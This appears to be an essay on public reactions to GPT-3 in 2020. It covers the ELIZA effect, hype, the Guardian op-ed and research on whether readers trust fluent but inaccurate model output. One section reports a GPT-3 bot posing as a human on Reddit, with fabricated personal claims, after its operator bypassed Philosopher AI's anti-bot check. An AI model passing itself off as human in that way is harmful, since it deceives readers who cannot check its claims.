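Amanda Askell, a philosopher who worked at OpenAI, labelled a funny story as cherry-picked and noted when an output was GPT-3's first attempt. She also invented a language, Roish, which was almost certainly not in GPT-3's training data, and GPT-3 worked out its rule from examples on the first try. Askell asked whether GPT-3 was generalising or only recombining patterns from its training data, and said she had begun to doubt that the two could easily be told apart.

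Perhaps the oddest exchange was Chalmers's. When a reader asked whether his openness to a conscious GPT-3 fitted with his own arguments about consciousness, he put the questions to GPT-3 until it produced answers he could endorse, which took two or three attempts. In its answer, a man named Bob owns a house and two cars, which tells us very little about his state of mind, but if somebody has broken into the house, we can safely say that Bob has fears and concerns. Chalmers added a note in brackets identifying "the key point", that structure can be evidence of consciousness without being what consciousness consists of. The argument is much clearer in his note than in the story about Bob. Although Chalmers knew how he had selected the text and said so, he still seems to have supplied a good part of its meaning himself.

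### The ELIZA effect

Vallor called ELIZA the great-grandmother of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because all three benefit from people's habit of judging a speaker's mind by how the speech sounds. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for a keyword and applied a rule attached to it, so a rule for "I am" could turn "I am unhappy" into "How long have you been unhappy?" If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on." According to Nautilus, ELIZA couldn't parse a sentence, and a long enough conversation exposed the trick.

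People confided in Weizenbaum's program, ELIZA. His secretary had watched him build it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The tendency to believe a program understands because its replies resemble a person's became known as the ELIZA effect.

In the Daily Nous symposium, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, described a mock interview in which GPT-3 played the novelist Terry Pratchett, who died in 2015. Within minutes, the Pratchett character was saying that it was scared and didn't want to be there. Shevlin was sure that he was not talking to a mind in any meaningful sense, but he felt "a twinge of obligation" to comfort it. He also warned readers that people shared the dramatic outputs, and that anyone who used GPT-3 would soon run into glaring mistakes.

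Shevlin felt as if he were talking to a person, although his expertise kept him from believing it. He wrote that knowing how the system works "doesn't dispel the charm". The term "ELIZA effect" tends to be used for both the feeling and the belief, but a reader who tweeted that a GPT-3 conversation was spooky may, like Shevlin, have had only the feeling.

The ELIZA effect explains why people would have been impressed whether or not GPT-3 understood anything, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to be impressed. GPT-3 answered 71% of the questions in TriviaQA, whereas ELIZA had a list of rules and no knowledge. The comparison works best for text that has no right answer. On 21 July Mitchell joked on Twitter that she had found GPT-3's killer application, writing horoscopes. The joke works because a horoscope depends on its reader to supply the meaning, as ELIZA did.

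### Excitement and false belief

In *GPT-3 and A Typology of Hype*, Delip Rao (2020), a machine learning researcher who had not applied for access to GPT-3, tried to classify reactions to it while the excitement was still going on. He charted people by how much direct experience they had with the technology and whether they promoted it or played it down.

| | Talked GPT-3 up | Talked it down |
| --- | --- | --- |
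| More direct experience | Its creators, and inventors who saw uses for it | People whom earlier promises had let down, and people attached to their own previous work |
| Less direct experience | Investors, futurists, and newcomers who could suddenly make an app | Contrarians, and people who repeated whatever they followed |

Rao also described "velvet-rope winners", who posted screenshots mainly to show that they had got in. Readers learned almost nothing from their posts, because many repeated examples that others had already shared. He thought investors' opinions should be heavily discounted too, because many investors relied on demonstrations and on what other investors were doing, and feared missing out.

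Neither axis measures whether a person was right. Somebody who couldn't program and saw GPT-3 turn a description into a web page had good reason to be excited, since that was new, but would have been wrong to conclude that it worked every time. Rao gave examples of plainly false or unfounded claims, such as that GPT-3 was sentient or that it was the next Bitcoin in terms of creating value. He may have been thinking of Manuel Araoz's article, whose headline made a similar comparison and whose text GPT-3 had written.

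Experience could also lead people to dismiss a real advance. Rao admitted that he did not recognise the importance of a famous 2012 result in image recognition until 2013 or 2014, and he suspected that researchers who called GPT-3 "just another language model" were repeating his mistake. He advised treating the results in demonstration videos as an upper bound on what the technology could do. That was sensible advice for anyone planning a product, but it wasn't strictly correct, because a better prompt sometimes produced better results than the one in the video.

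He was too quick to dismiss sceptics without direct experience as having "no signal". When the Guardian published its essay on 8 September, some of the most useful objections came from people who had seen only the article. Junkee's *‘The Guardian’ Published An Op-Ed By An AI* collected several. One reader pointed out that GPT-3 wrote about world domination because people write about AI that way. Alex Engler quoted the editors' note about combining eight outputs and told the newspaper, "this sucks." The computer scientist Laura Nolan thought it irresponsible to print the essay without explaining that GPT-3 generates text and doesn't think.

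In the physics forum thread *Is GPT-3 a Threat to Human Creativity and Intelligence?*, one member shared the essay as something GPT-3 had written "completely on its own". Another replied that this wasn't fair, since people had written the introduction and assembled the article from eight outputs. Both had access to the same page, but only the second member had taken in the note at the bottom.

Many other reactions were fearful or joking, and it is often impossible to tell which. One person tweeted that the robot "CLEARLY wants to kill us all". Junkee's staff said in the headline that they were terrified, but in the article they called the essay one of the least convincing opinion pieces they had read in a while. The essay was meant to persuade people not to fear AI, and at least these readers found it fluent but unpersuasive. However, Junkee chose the tweets, so they can't show what a typical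 reader thought.

Some professional commentators also reacted strongly. By the time Marcus and Davis published their criticism in MIT Technology Review on 22 August, hundreds of media outlets had written about GPT-3. Farhad Manjoo, a columnist for The New York Times, found its abilities amazing and humbling but also rather frightening. That was a reasonable response to a machine that could write passable prose and code, and a person could share it without being mistaken about how often the machine was right.

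### A week on Reddit

In the autumn, GPT-3 reached people who didn't know they were reading its output. An account named thegentlemetre began answering questions on AskReddit, a forum with more than 30 million members, about once a minute. According to The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020), it posted for just over a week. The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* adds that it also posted on a science forum and that some of its posts received hundreds of upvotes.

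The account's most popular answer was a story about a colony of people who live in elevator shafts. In another, it claimed that the Illuminati had controlled humanity since the beginning of time. When someone asked formerly suicidal users what had helped them, the account credited supportive parents, teachers and friends. That answer had 157 upvotes and several heartfelt replies when The Next Web reported on it.

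An upvote may mean only that a person liked a story. The heartfelt replies are better evidence that readers believed a person wrote it, because people rarely console an author they think is a program. The answer's claims about its author's life were all false, since GPT-3 has no parents and never went to school. But readers had no way to check those claims, and the general point, that support from family and teachers helps, was reasonable.

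Gizmodo found many threads in which users talked to the account as if it were a person, and many others in which they called it a bot. Some answers gave users reason for suspicion. The reply to a question about purchases made to keep up with the Joneses began, "There is no such thing as Jones, there are only humans."

The account was exposed after a Reddit user posted in disbelief that anyone could write such long replies so quickly, sometimes within a minute of the question. The writer Philip Winston saw the post, read some of the answers, and thought they resembled GPT-3's writing, so he raised the possibility on a forum about GPT-3. A user there named Wiskkey noticed that the answers were similar to the output of Philosopher AI, the website that wrote short essays on request. The answers also tended to be six paragraphs long, the site's limit.

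Murat Ayfer, the creator of Philosopher AI, confirmed the match. Somebody had reverse-engineered its iPhone app to bypass its check against bots, and Ayfer blocked the workaround. The account then posted a couple of single-sentence replies, probably written by its owner. One answered "You're probably right" to a suggestion that the bot would do less well on a forum for adults.

Winston and Wiskkey recognised GPT-3's writing because they had read a lot of its output, but they first noticed the account because it posted so quickly. If its owner had posted the same answers only a few times a day, perhaps nobody would have looked closely.

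### Do readers take fluency for accuracy?

Shares, upvotes and headlines don't show what readers believed. The experiments described earlier don't either, because they tested only whether people could tell GPT-3's articles from ones written by journalists. A few studies come closer to measuring belief.

Two studies measured how credible people found AI-written articles. In a study published in 2020, Sarah Kreps and colleagues found that people considered news articles by GPT-2 about as credible as articles by journalists, or more so. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* reports that American survey respondents rated GPT-3's articles at least as trustworthy and well written as the real propaganda that researchers had based them on. Propaganda is a low standard for comparison. Neither result shows whether readers could tell true statements from false ones.

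Giovanni Spitale and colleagues tested this with tweets. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, 697 people in five countries judged whether tweets by GPT-3 and by real users were true. They recognised false tweets by people 92% of the time and GPT-3's false tweets 89% of the time. The review concludes that GPT-3 was better at misinforming people, though the difference was only three percentage points. The tweets were on topics where many people already knew the common myths, which probably helped them spot the false ones.

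Readers do much worse when they don't know the subject. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 medical questions from a website where doctors answer patients, using text-davinci-002 rather than the base model of 2020. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each answer, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low.

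The researchers then showed a selection of answers to 96 people without saying where they came from. People judged 95% of GPT-3's high-accuracy answers valid, 87% of its low-accuracy answers, and 81% of the doctors' answers. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, but it is worrying that people did not rate the doctors' answers higher. Combining these rates with the shares in the full set shows that a reader's approval was a poor guide to accuracy. An answer picked at random had a 56% chance of being in the high-accuracy group, and one that a reader had judged valid had a 58% chance.

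People also said they understood GPT-3's answers better than the doctors'. Some of the doctors had written hurriedly, with spelling mistakes and broken sentences, so GPT-3's answers may have won partly because they were written more clearly. If so, people confused fluency with accuracy, as critics had feared in 2020, but the study didn't vary the quality of the writing separately.

The same study gives a reason to doubt the experts' ratings. Physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them well below the doctors' answers, while other physicians who didn't know found no significant difference. The two groups contained different people, so knowing the source may not explain the whole gap. But the four physicians who rated accuracy also knew they were reading AI answers, and some of the 44% may have been rated low for that reason. A "low" rating could also consist mostly of "maybe"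 judgments, so it didn't always mean the answer was wrong.

Experts were better than others at recognising an author they knew well, but not by as much as one might expect. In 2022 Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and Matthew Crosby reported on a version of GPT-3 further trained on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on Dennett picked his real answer out from four by the model about half the time, where guessing would succeed one time in five. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review, notes that the researchers had expected experts to do better and that ordinary readers did worse. The blogger TB was right to say in *The Automatic C* (2022) that even experts could be fooled, but did not mention that they were right far more often than chance.

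### What models know and what users think they know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the gap between the probabilities a model assigned to its answers and users' confidence in those answers. They recruited 301 people in the United States, gave each 40 questions with a model's answers, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia. In the basic version of the experiment, people also saw the model's ordinary explanation of its answer.

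The researchers scored people's judgments in a way that ignores how trusting they were overall. The score is the chance that a person gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models. The models' internal probabilities, which people could not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore held a good deal of information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached readers through the text.

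People also tended to overestimate how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", which is no real difference.

Readers' confidence fell sharply when the model wrote that it was not sure. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, and in this subset people were noticeably better at spotting wrong answers. This was a calculation on existing data rather than a new experiment, but it suggests that readers would use accurate signals of uncertainty if models gave them.

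Current models don't yet give very good warnings when their answers may be wrong. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that models' confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average. They are most overconfident on hard tasks, where a warning would be most useful, and underconfident on the easiest.

Newer models often show their reasoning, or a summary of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether this helps people judge answers, using five groups of 25 high school graduates. Each person saw eight problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with four right and four wrong answers from an AI, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. The acceptance rates below are derived from the study's pooled results.

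| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides really help. The table supports part of this. People who saw a one-sided argument accepted more of the wrong answers as well as more of the right ones. But the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2. People who saw it judged 60% of answers correctly, the same as those who saw both sides. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of five or six points there could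 easily be due to chance. The firmest finding is that every group did badly, with four of the five accepting more than half of the wrong answers.

These numbers don't apply directly to 2020. The later studies used other models and asked people about subjects they didn't know, and the researchers chose to include a high share of wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. In 2020, some mistakes were obvious, such as the answer that the sun has one eye, and many of the most popular posts were jokes, stories or code. The comparison is closest for posts such as GPT-3's spreadsheet of American states, where wrong population figures looked as plausible as correct ones.

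Part of the result does apply to the base model. When Sabeti reran Kevin Lacker's question about bonks and quoits with a different prompt, he could see from the word probabilities that the reply was far from certain. Someone who saw the same reply in a screenshot would not have seen this.
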